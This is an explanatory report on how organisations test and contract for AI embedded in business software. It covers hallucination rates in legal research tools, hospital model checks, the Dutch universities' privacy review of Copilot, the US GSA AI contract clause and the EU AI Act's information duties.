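Lawyers use research software to find the cases and statutes that bear on a client's problem, and a wrong answer can reach a judge. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the US market. In 2023 and early 2024, both added AI assistants that retrieve legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

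In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not later drop questions that made a product look good or bad. Some questions came from bar exam practice papers, some concerned points on which courts differ or the law had recently changed, and 22 contained a false assumption to see whether the product would correct it. The researchers pasted each question into the product by hand and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person graded answers without seeing the earlier grades and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

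The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as incomplete if it refused to answer or cited no proper authority.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
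| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI was less reliable than Lexis+ AI once incomplete answers are taken into account, as the last column shows. It seldom gave a complete answer, and nearly half of the complete answers it did give contained an error. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database, so retrieval helps.

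LexisNexis's promise about its linked citations may have been literally true, because a link can lead to a real case that says the opposite of what the product claims. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling on car searches as good law and cited as support the later case that had overturned it. After the tests, LexisNexis released a second generation of the product and explained that it was promising sound linked citations, not perfection. A lawyer who had read only the original slogan could easily have expected more than that.

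Westlaw's errors included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but its assistant sometimes repeated a point from such a case without citing it. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to flagged cases. If so, the feature was meant to keep bad law out of answers, but it also removed the reader's best clue that a point came from an overruled case.

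The product Magesh and colleagues most needed to test was AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters sold to law firms but did not make generally available to universities. The company refused their requests for access three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and not the full body of cases and statutes. This narrow library explains many of the tool's incomplete answers and made it a poor substitute for a general research tool. Thomson Reuters gave them access to AI-Assisted Research after the first results came out. When the researchers tested it in May 2024, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

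These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, when AI-Assisted Research appears to have run on GPT-4. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a law firm's software may no longer get a third of answers wrong, but the problem may not have gone away. The researchers traced 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning, which a stronger model might well fix. But 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations involved a failure to find the right documents, and replacing the language model would not fix the search system. A firm could test its current product on a sample of the same questions in an afternoon.

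### Which hospitals check

Michigan Medicine and Mass General Brigham employ researchers who can test a vendor's model, but many hospitals have nobody to do it. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which draws on survey research that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models check the models' accuracy on local patients and 44% check for bias. Well-resourced health systems run these checks much more often than rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly remote hospitals.

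Even the 61% figure may overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. Surveys of this kind count any check a hospital reports, which could be a year of silent testing or a few hours of work in a spreadsheet. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a later survey with a stricter standard. It counted only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their predictive models, and it asked separately about accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch.

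Small hospitals lack patients as well as staff. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for retraining the sepsis model. In Dutta and colleagues' study, Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals recorded a combined 11,215 visits and 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need about 17 months to reach 35,000 visits. The 102 cases are too few to say much about how well the model works for any particular group of patients. These two hospitals could use data from the larger hospitals in their system. An independent rural hospital would have to run the version trained on other hospitals' patients, and would be the least able to tell whether it worked.

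### Dutch universities and Copilot

Customers that cannot each examine a product can share the work. In 2024, SURF, an IT cooperative set up by Dutch universities and research institutions, carried out a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot with the consultancy Privacy Company. This is a study of what a product does with personal data and what harm could follow. It covered use by employees and adult students, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

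The assessment identified four high risks, and in December 2024 SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot. Institutions could act on this advice because, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025), staff and students could use Copilot only if their institution allowed it.

In response, Aleš Holeček, one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, committed the company to working on the concerns, and Microsoft later published a list of measures. It then negotiated at length with SURF and SLM, the office that manages the Dutch government's dealings with large suppliers. In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported that two medium and nine low risks remained. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*,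 the updated assessment ran to 217 pages, which gives some idea of the work each university would have faced alone.

SURF and SLM reassessed Copilot again in May 2026. Kimmijser (2026) says in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the four original risks have been "mitigated or reduced" and that schools and public bodies can continue to use Copilot responsibly. Kimmijser leads Microsoft's public sector business, so this is the vendor's summary of an assessment of its own product. A "reduced" risk may still need managing, and each institution remains responsible for assessing its own use.

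A privacy assessment can establish where a recording goes and how long Microsoft keeps it, but unlike the sepsis and legal studies, it does not measure how often the software's output, here meeting summaries, is wrong. It can also go out of date quickly. The May verdict came before Microsoft announced its December change to the default for Claude in Europe, so a university that relied on the verdict would need to ask SURF whether it still holds.

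### Who could test, and when

In each case, the evaluators' access depended on their position. The Michigan researchers worked for an Epic customer, so their own hospital's records contained both the model's scores and the patients' later diagnoses. SURF represented a whole country's universities, so Microsoft risked losing sales if it didn't cooperate. Magesh and colleagues were academics with neither advantage, and they got access to the product they wanted only after publishing results that embarrassed its maker. Customers or their employers paid much of the cost. SURF commissioned Privacy Company, and Cisco Research helped fund Kamran and colleagues' work at Michigan.

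Products were often in use for years before anyone published an independent test. The first sepsis model had been on sale for about three years, and hundreds of hospitals were using it, when the 2021 study appeared. The second version came out in November 2022, and its first outside validation, from a single emergency department, followed in 2025. Researchers tested the legal tools much sooner, within about six months of launch, perhaps because anyone with an account and legal training can check an answer. SURF was the only evaluator to publish its advice early enough for many customers to act on it before turning the product on.

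All the vendors made changes after the evaluations. Epic rebuilt its model, LexisNexis narrowed its promise and Microsoft reduced the risks that SURF had identified. It is hard to know how much the evaluations contributed, especially in Epic's case, since Epic would probably have replaced a model from 2018 eventually. SURF's influence is the clearest, because Microsoft negotiated directly over its list of risks.

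Averaging these results would give a poor estimate for business software in general. Researchers tend to study products that are popular, boldly marketed or already under suspicion, and they favour tasks with an answer they can look up, such as a diagnosis or a court ruling. The published results could also be too favourable. Patel and colleagues warn that studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, and the hospitals that publish tend to have the staff to configure a model well. Vendors that refuse access may be missing from the research entirely. A hallucination rate of 17% in legal research is a reason to test a tool that summarises a housing association's meetings or ranks its job applicants, but it is a poor predictor of the result.

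## What do contracts let customers demand?

Before the housing association tests its meeting summaries, it needs to know whether its contract allows testing. It probably didn't negotiate that contract, because vendors sell most business software on standard terms. A customer accepts these by signing an order form, ticking a box or starting to use the product. US government buyers call them commercial supplier agreements. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) defines them broadly enough to include text shown on screen during installation.

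### The vendor's standard terms

Standard terms usually let the vendor change the service. Zoom, for example, explicitly reserves the right to change its models "at any time". Some vendors promise not to remove important functions during a subscription. That promise gives little protection when the vendor swaps a model, because a function such as summarizing is still there even if the summaries are worse.

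Vendors also disclaim accuracy, typically by supplying AI output "as is" and making the customer responsible for checking it. This is partly fair, since no vendor can promise that every summary will be right, and the customer's staff were at the meeting and can check it. But the same disclaimer covers a product that gets one summary in a hundred wrong and one that gets one in ten wrong. If an update raises the association's error rate from 1% to 10%, the association will have good reason to complain, but the vendor probably won't have breached the contract.

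Even if the vendor does break the contract, a liability cap limits what the customer can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the association pays £500 a month, which makes the cap £6,000. To show that an update had doubled the rate of serious failures from 2% to 4%, its staff might need 380 hours of grading. At £20 an hour that costs £7,600, more than the association could win. (Claims by people outside the contract, such as a tenant whose repair never happened, follow different rules.)

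Some contract terms restrict testing itself. The best-known example is the DeWitt clause, which bans customers from publishing speed test results without the software company's permission. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who published tests in the early 1980s in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added the ban to its licence, and other software companies copied it.

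These restrictions vary in scope. The association could still grade summaries of its own meetings under a ban on publishing results or on testing to build a rival product. A ban on all benchmarking without the vendor's consent could cover even a private spreadsheet of graded summaries, though a vendor seems unlikely to sue over one.

A ban on publishing test results stops customers from pooling them, which may be the only way to catch a rare fault. Vendors worry, with some reason, that a rival or a careless tester will set the product up badly and publish the result. Amazon's cloud terms have dealt with this worry better than a ban does. Under those terms, customers can publish tests if they give enough detail for others to repeat them and let Amazon test their own products in return.

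### What customers negotiate for

A customer that spends enough can remove some of these terms and add its own. The table lists the additions that matter most for an embedded model and what the vendor needs from its model provider before it can safely agree to them.

| Term | What the customer gets | What the vendor needs from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Named models | A current list of the models behind each feature | Usually nothing |
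| Notice of changes | Time to prepare before a model changes | Early notice of the provider's own changes |
| Pinned version | A model that stays the same for a stated time | A promise to keep serving that version |
| Test access | Permission to test, and an account to do it with | Usually nothing |
| Audit rights | A look at the vendor's records and controls | Access to the provider's records for its share of the work |
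| Incident notice | A prompt warning of a data breach or serious failure | A prompt warning from the provider |
| Exit rights | Its data back, deletion of copies, and release from future fees | Deletion of any copies the provider holds |
| Flow-down clause | The same duties on the vendor's suppliers | The provider's agreement to those duties |

The last column shows why vendors refuse many of these demands. A vendor rents its models under a contract too, and a small vendor probably just clicked to accept it. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If a vendor promised its own customers 90 days' notice of every replacement and Anthropic gave only 60, the vendor could break its promise through no fault of its own. Similarly, a vendor cannot safely promise to keep a pinned version for two years if the model's maker has committed to only one.

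A vendor can reduce its dependence on a model provider by running an open-weight model on its own servers, since no one else can retire the vendor's copy. The vendor must then pay to run the model and may give up some quality. A vendor as large as Microsoft can also renegotiate with the provider. Anthropic's models first came to Copilot under Anthropic's terms and later moved under Microsoft's. A company with twenty employees has little chance of negotiating a similar change.

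Vendors can rely too heavily on the excuse that they depend on their model providers. A vendor can name its models and allow tests on its own, and providers don't force it to switch to a cheaper model mid-contract. A well-written contract therefore treats changes the vendor chooses differently from changes a provider imposes. The US government's new clause for buying AI is based on this distinction.

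### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which much of the US government buys commercial products, including software. On 28 September 2026, it announced the final text of clause GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's written regulations for a whole category of contracts. This allowed GSA to start using it before formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

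The clause covers much of the software in which customers encounter embedded models. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, a document or productivity tool with a large language model inside, or something similar. The model must be a material feature of the product and must receive or produce government data. The clause has no effect if the agency neither needs nor uses the AI features. An agency could therefore buy a video-meeting tool and leave the AI summaries off without triggering the clause. If the vendor later turned summaries on by default and staff began to use them, the clause would presumably start to apply.

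When a contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs. Zava reports that this overlap must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. "Reasonable efforts" obliges the contractor to try but does not guarantee access, and most private customers do not have even this right.

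The contractor must also report within seven calendar days any material change that makes outputs less accurate or more biased, or that weakens the model's safeguards. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm the contractor found. Besides new models, this duty could cover changes that a list of model names would miss, such as a new system prompt or search method.

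The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that never measures its error rate may have nothing to report. The clause therefore places the greatest burden on contractors that are already careful, such as those that measure every week and will have to report any decline in performance.

The government's right to test makes up for some of this. An agency may run its own automated tests on the deployed system, configured as its employees use it, and the contractor must make "best efforts" to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. The government's clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, so a vendor's ban on benchmarking would not stop an agency from testing.

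The clause also addresses a gap in Microsoft's audit log, which may not show which model wrote a given answer. Zava describes a duty to provide a summary of the system's intermediate steps, including which model the router chose and which documents the system retrieved. An agency must be able to get this summary through an API. With it, an investigator could learn whether one model or two had worked on a report that contained an invented figure. The duty covers only steps that the system performs and records. If a required capability is missing when the government awards the contract, the contractor must try to build it and offer an alternative in the meantime.

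At the end of a contract, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a search system uses to represent the meaning of a text. This list is worth copying because a vendor that deletes the association's recordings but keeps the search index built from them still holds much of what people said.

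Contracts can also protect records of use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a category called "government usage context" for records that reveal how the government works or what it is planning. Usage records can reveal a private company's plans too. If its managers suddenly ask an assistant dozens of questions about redundancy law, the vendor can infer from its logs that job cuts may be coming, even if no prompt mentions them.

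A contractor that discovers a material violation of the clause must tell the government within 72 hours. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

### When somebody else retires the model

Most contractors do not control when their models are retired, and the clause allows for that. If a third party sets the date, the contractor must pass on the provider's notice within five business days of receiving it. It must also make best efforts to provide access to the successor model as soon as that model is available. In these cases, the 30-day overlap is a goal rather than a requirement.

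Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5. To see what an agency might get in practice, suppose a contractor used the model, passed the notice on as late as permitted and needed 30 days to fit the successor into its product.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Days until the old model stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Anthropic notifies the contractor | 61 |
| 7 October | The contractor notifies the agency | 54 |
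| 6 November | The successor is ready to test inside the product | 24 |
| 30 November | The old model stops working | 0 |

The agency has 24 days for its tests (61 − 7 − 30), six fewer than the clause sets for a major version, even though the contractor has followed the rules. Only 13 of those are working days, excluding weekends, Veterans Day and Thanksgiving.

Whether 13 days is enough depends on what the agency did beforehand. If it already has graded outputs from the old model for 500 meetings, it can run the same meetings through the successor. Grading those 500 summaries at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, or between ten and eleven working days for one person. An agency that starts with nothing has to build its test and grade both versions in the same 13 days. Zava likewise says that an evaluation window is of little use to customers without their own test suite.

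Vendors can also withdraw the tools that customers use to test models. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers use to run and score tests of models, to shut down on the same day that Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. A customer that relied on Evals would have had to move its tests to another tool while using them to evaluate a new model.

The contractor's 30 days of integration matter more than its seven days for sending an email. To give the agency the full 30-day overlap, the contractor would need to have the successor working in the product within 31 days of hearing from Anthropic (61 − 30), so it would have to start almost at once. It could also let the agency test an early version while the contractor's engineers are still adjusting the prompts. The agency would have to repeat some tests on the finished version, but it would find the worst problems sooner.

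The third-party exception should not cover a contractor that chooses to drop a model. Glean stopped offering Sonnet 4.5 five months before Anthropic announced the retirement. A federal contractor that did the same would still have to make reasonable efforts to give the agency the full 30 or 15 days. It is less clear how the overlap would work for a router that shifts requests among five models every hour. Treating each shift as a replacement would be absurd, but a vendor could effectively retire a model by gradually sending it fewer requests.

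### From the first draft to the last

GSA's first draft went much further. The agency released it on 6 March 2026 in a routine update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. It gave companies two weeks to respond, and later extended the deadline to 3 April. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to put the clause into all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which would have included older predictive models as well as language models.

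Some of the rights in the final text date from the March draft. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes provisions for access to successor models and advance notice of material changes. The draft also let the government run benchmarks at any time without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The final text dropped other provisions, including one that gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned that contractors might have to renegotiate their agreements with AI providers to comply.

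GSA published a second draft on 17 June. It applied only where a large language model would process government data, which left out predictive models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the protections contractors gained. GSA withdrew the sweeping licence, capped the cost of removing a system, and promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before it terminated a contract for cause. It also let contractors leave trade secrets out of the documentation they owed. A vendor could plausibly claim that its system prompt is a trade secret, so this concession may have denied the government some of the information that would best explain a failure.

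#### Which products count

GSA's June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) gives word processors as an example. If GSA had kept this exemption, the clause might not have covered Copilot in Word, although a federal employee is at least as likely to encounter a language model there as in a specialised AI product.

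The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the exemption. A company that sells one product to millions of customers can't easily run a different version for a single agency, and a small developer may decide that government sales are not worth the trouble. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised the related problem that it was unclear when an LLM had "processed" data. An email program might pass every message through a model to sort it, even if no one at the agency had asked for AI.

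GSA's final text drops the exemption and names document and productivity tools among the products it covers. To address the worry about incidental AI, it instead bases coverage on whether the model is a material feature of the product and whether the government uses it. This seems the better test, because a summary of a disciplinary meeting can do the same harm whether it comes from a specialised system or a button in a word processor. A model that sorts junk mail, on the other hand, probably isn't a material feature of an email program. People will disagree about cases in between, such as a spreadsheet that suggests formulas.

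#### How far up the chain the duties reach

Industry objected most to the flow-down requirements. The June draft applied these requirements to companies according to each company's role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements would reach developers and service providers that might not be party to the main contract. A contractor would have had to get promises from a model developer that had never dealt with the government and might not want to.

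A vendor that downloads an open-weight model may have no contact at the developer to ask for contract terms, because the developer posts the model online under the same public licence for everyone. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called it unworkable to pass contract obligations down to these developers. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a different principle, which Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

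GSA largely adopted it. A supplier now takes on the clause's duties only if it handles government data in connection with the contract and helps design, develop, deploy or run the AI. The main contractor must make best efforts to vet such suppliers and show its compliance through contract terms, suppliers' written statements and records of its checks.

Nvidia's principle makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it. It works less well for quality, because the developer of an open-weight model may be the only company that knows what went into the training data, and under the final text it may have no obligations to the government. The agency can still hold the contractor responsible for the finished product, but the contractor may not be able to explain what went wrong.

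Foreign control is a partial exception. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models whose developers publish only the weights are not exempt. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model on which Cursor built Composer 2, is one of these, so a contractor with a similar product would have trouble keeping quiet about where its model came from.

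#### Tests the vendor cannot see

The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks and give vendors time to fix any problems the tests revealed. Private tests are harder to game, but a vendor that learns only that it has failed cannot correct the fault or show that the test was wrong. An agency could keep most of its test cases private and share a few that the vendor failed, which would be enough for an engineer to start working on a fix.

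The final text lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The June draft allowed the government to suspend a system only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, but the final text has no such limit. The government could suspend a vendor's product over a standard the vendor had never seen.

GSA has softened its requirements for the model's answers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the June draft, whose "unbiased AI principles" were one point of dispute. GSA has removed most of that language, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have the model put accuracy and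 objectivity first and admit uncertainty. This requirement is easier to accept but hard to enforce, because it sets no error rate. An agency that wants fewer than 2% of its summaries to contain a serious mistake still has to write that into the order.

GSA kept the requirement that its own terms take precedence. Alston & Bird records complaints at a July listening session that the clause would override standard commercial licences. That was much of the government's aim, because a click-through agreement could otherwise take away its right to test.

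PSC had also asked for a phased timetable. GSA put the clause into effect three weeks after announcing it and planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in early November. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that commenters who were relieved by the final version still worried about how it would work in practice. It is too early to tell how it will, because few contracts have had time to go through a model change under the clause.

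### Public buyers in Europe and in US cities

The European Commission publishes model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, through its online community for public purchasers. The 2025 edition has a full version for uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and a lighter one for other uses. Using the clauses is voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to its main contract, which deals with price and liability. The clauses cover technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, audits and the supplier's duty to help explain the system's output.

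The European clauses start from what the buyer will use the system for, so a council could use them to specify how accurate a tool for ranking applicants has to be. GSA's clauses are stronger on what happens after the purchase, with deadlines in days for when a model changes or becomes unavailable. A buyer of meeting summaries would benefit from combining the European accuracy requirement with GSA's deadlines.

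Neither helps a buyer that never negotiates. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that AI could reach a city without the usual competitive process, for example in a purchase too small to need one. Embedded models make this problem worse. A city that bought video-meeting software in 2022 had no reason to ask for notice of model changes, and when the vendor added an AI summary button three years later, the city had no new contract in which to ask.

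Even GSA cannot rewrite its existing contracts on its own. According to Koses, a contracting officer may add new regulatory terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor must get something in return. For most customers, the best time to ask for new terms is before signing or at renewal, when the vendor could still lose the sale.

### What a small customer can get

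The housing association could propose GSA's clause to its vendor, but the vendor is unlikely to accept it. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". A vendor's willingness to accept a term depends heavily on whether the term requires it to do something special for one customer.

Several useful terms require almost no special work from the vendor. It can email the association about model changes, using the same notice for every other customer. It can confirm in writing that the association may test its own account and discuss the results privately with other customers. It can promise to return the association's data in a usable format and delete the rest. A vendor's refusal of all these terms is some evidence that it will be uncooperative later.

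For forced changes, the association can copy GSA's rule almost word for word and ask the vendor to pass on a provider's model retirement notice within five business days. The vendor would only have to watch for these notices and forward them. The rule would also stop a vendor from spending a month on the replacement before telling anyone.

A right to leave is harder to get than any promise about quality, and probably worth more. The association could ask for the right to cancel within 60 days of a change of model and recover its prepaid fees. It would not have to prove that the summaries had got worse, and the liability cap would matter much less. The vendor may object that it changes models every few weeks, so every customer could leave at any time. A reasonable compromise would limit the right to a change of model provider, or to a rise in failures on a test agreed at signing. Paying by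 the month gives a customer much the same freedom without negotiation, usually at a higher price.

Customers usually cannot get pinned versions, parallel access or audits of the vendor's records, because the vendor would have to do separate work for a single customer. But some vendors sell part of this to everyone, as Salesforce does by letting customers choose which models their agents use. A small customer may therefore do better to compare what products already offer than to negotiate over one of them.

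Small customers can also bargain together, as the Dutch universities did with Microsoft through SURF. If 200 housing associations each pay £6,000 a year for the same meeting tool, together they spend £1.2 million a year. One negotiator could ask on their behalf for notice, testing rights and a shared test account. The associations would have to agree on what they wanted and split the negotiator's fee, but each would pay far less than it would for its own lawyer.

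GSA's clause may indirectly help customers outside the federal government. A vendor that sells to federal agencies now has a reason to build a way for customers to test the live product and to try a successor model before the old one is withdrawn. The vendor can then offer this feature to its other customers at little extra cost, but the clause doesn't require it to, and it may charge for the feature or keep it for its government edition.

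The association should test whatever it manages to get before relying on it. Zava suggests using the trial period to run a test on the live product, retrieve a record of what the system did and check it for gaps. The association could also ask for a sample deletion record, to learn before the contract starts how long the vendor's staff take to find out who can produce one.

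## What information does the law require vendors to pass on?

A customer too small to negotiate for information may still have a legal right to it, depending on what the product does. From December 2027, EU law will generally require the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants to tell customers how accurate it is, but will not require this of the vendor of a meeting summariser. US rules cover only certain industries and decisions, and in the past year federal agencies have loosened one set of these rules and proposed to drop another.

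The EU's AI Act contains the longest chain of duties. It covers companies based outside the EU that sell AI systems or general-purpose models there, so an American vendor with European customers has to comply (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). To follow the chain, suppose an Irish housing association uses a meeting summariser and a tool that ranks job applicants, and both vendors rent the same language model.

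### From the model provider to the vendor

Both vendors have a right to documentation from the model provider. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to give vendors who intend to build on it enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

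The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a model provider must give vendors, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. Some of this is more than leading developers publish, but the list contains no test results or error rates. The provider must record its evaluation results in a separate file and show it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities if they ask. A vendor could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing some results. The general wording of Article 53 supports that argument, but the list doesn't settle whether providers must share results with vendors.

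Article 53 also lets model providers withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and it doesn't require them to tell the vendor that something is missing. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give vendors any documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. This exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 53 probably doesn't cover the speech-recognition model that transcribes the association's meetings, because it does only one kind of task, so the vendor may have no legal right to learn how often that model gets a name wrong.

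Neither vendor has to give the association any of this documentation. The model provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, which the association could read if it knew which model it was using.

### Extra duties for high-risk systems

The ranking tool's vendor can ask for more, because the Act treats software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that do only minor preparatory work, but never tools that profile people, and ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended this article in July to list AI models explicitly among the supplies it covers.

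The companies still have to agree on what help is necessary. A start-up that clicked to accept a model provider's terms has little power to demand test results. The omnibus may improve the start-up's position slightly, because breaches of this duty now carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models from the written agreement. Formally, Moonshot would therefore need an agreement with every European vendor that built a hiring tool on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. GSA, by contrast, decided not to impose contract duties on developers that never handle the government's data. The EU's rule would give vendors better information if developers complied, but a vendor may struggle to get an agreement from a company it has never dealt with.

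### What the customer receives

Under Article 13, the vendor of the ranking tool must supply instructions for use. These must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and how the vendor measured it, the circumstances that could make the tool fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also explain how staff can interpret the rankings and keep control over decisions. The article doesn't list the underlying model's name among the required information. The vendor must describe its use of other companies' models in a technical file, but that file is for the authorities.

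The accuracy figure would be more than most customers get now, but it is easy to misread. No later event shows whether a hiring tool ranked candidates correctly. If the vendor counts a ranking as accurate when it agrees with past recruiters, a score of 90% could mean that the tool has learned their prejudices. The vendor also generally assesses the tool's compliance itself, so nobody outside the company has to check the figure before the tool goes on sale.

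Under Article 26, the association must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, check that the data it enters is suitable, and monitor how the tool performs. If it suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Some organisations, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's rights before using the tool. The omnibus lets them refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents.

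The association gets far less information about the meeting summariser, which isn't high-risk when it only records what people said. Article 50 requires vendors to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in. A summary seems to go further than that, though a vendor could argue otherwise. Even if the text is marked, the mark shows only that AI produced it, not which model was used or how often the product makes up a deadline.

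| | Meeting summariser | Tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider to vendor | The documentation in Annex XII | The same, plus whatever their written agreement specifies |
| Vendor to customer | At most, a machine-readable mark on the text | Instructions that state accuracy, limitations and how to oversee the tool |
| Customer's own duties | Support its staff in learning about AI | The same, plus oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to applicants |
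| Person affected | No specific right to an explanation | Can ask the customer to explain the tool's part in some decisions |

Data protection law applies to both products, so the association gets a list of subprocessors for each. But for the summariser, the AI Act doesn't require the vendor to pass on the documentation it holds under the Act. There is a case for this, since Europe has thousands of minor AI features and a long manual for each would help very few people. The weakness is that the Act classifies products by their intended use. A summary of a disciplinary meeting can lead to someone losing their job, even if the vendor intended it only as a record.

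### When the customer changes the purpose

Suppose the association uses the summariser, an ordinary office tool, to select staff by asking it which candidate did best in recorded job interviews. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the rule that a deployer can count as a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The association would then owe the duties that normally fall on the vendor, including the technical file and the assessment of compliance.

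Under the omnibus, the original vendor must give organisations in this position enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations and were not in any institution's earlier position.

A vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service may be enough. This is fair to a company that never intended its meeting tool to be used to assess people, but vendors of general office software all have a strong reason to add the sentence. The association would therefore probably have the provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them, so its safest course is not to ask the summariser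 to compare candidates.

### Dates after the omnibus

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The association can already use the ranking tool, but the vendor doesn't yet have to supply the instructions that Article 13 describes.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including marks on AI-generated content from new products |
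| 2 December 2026 | The same marks for products already on sale before 2 August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices |
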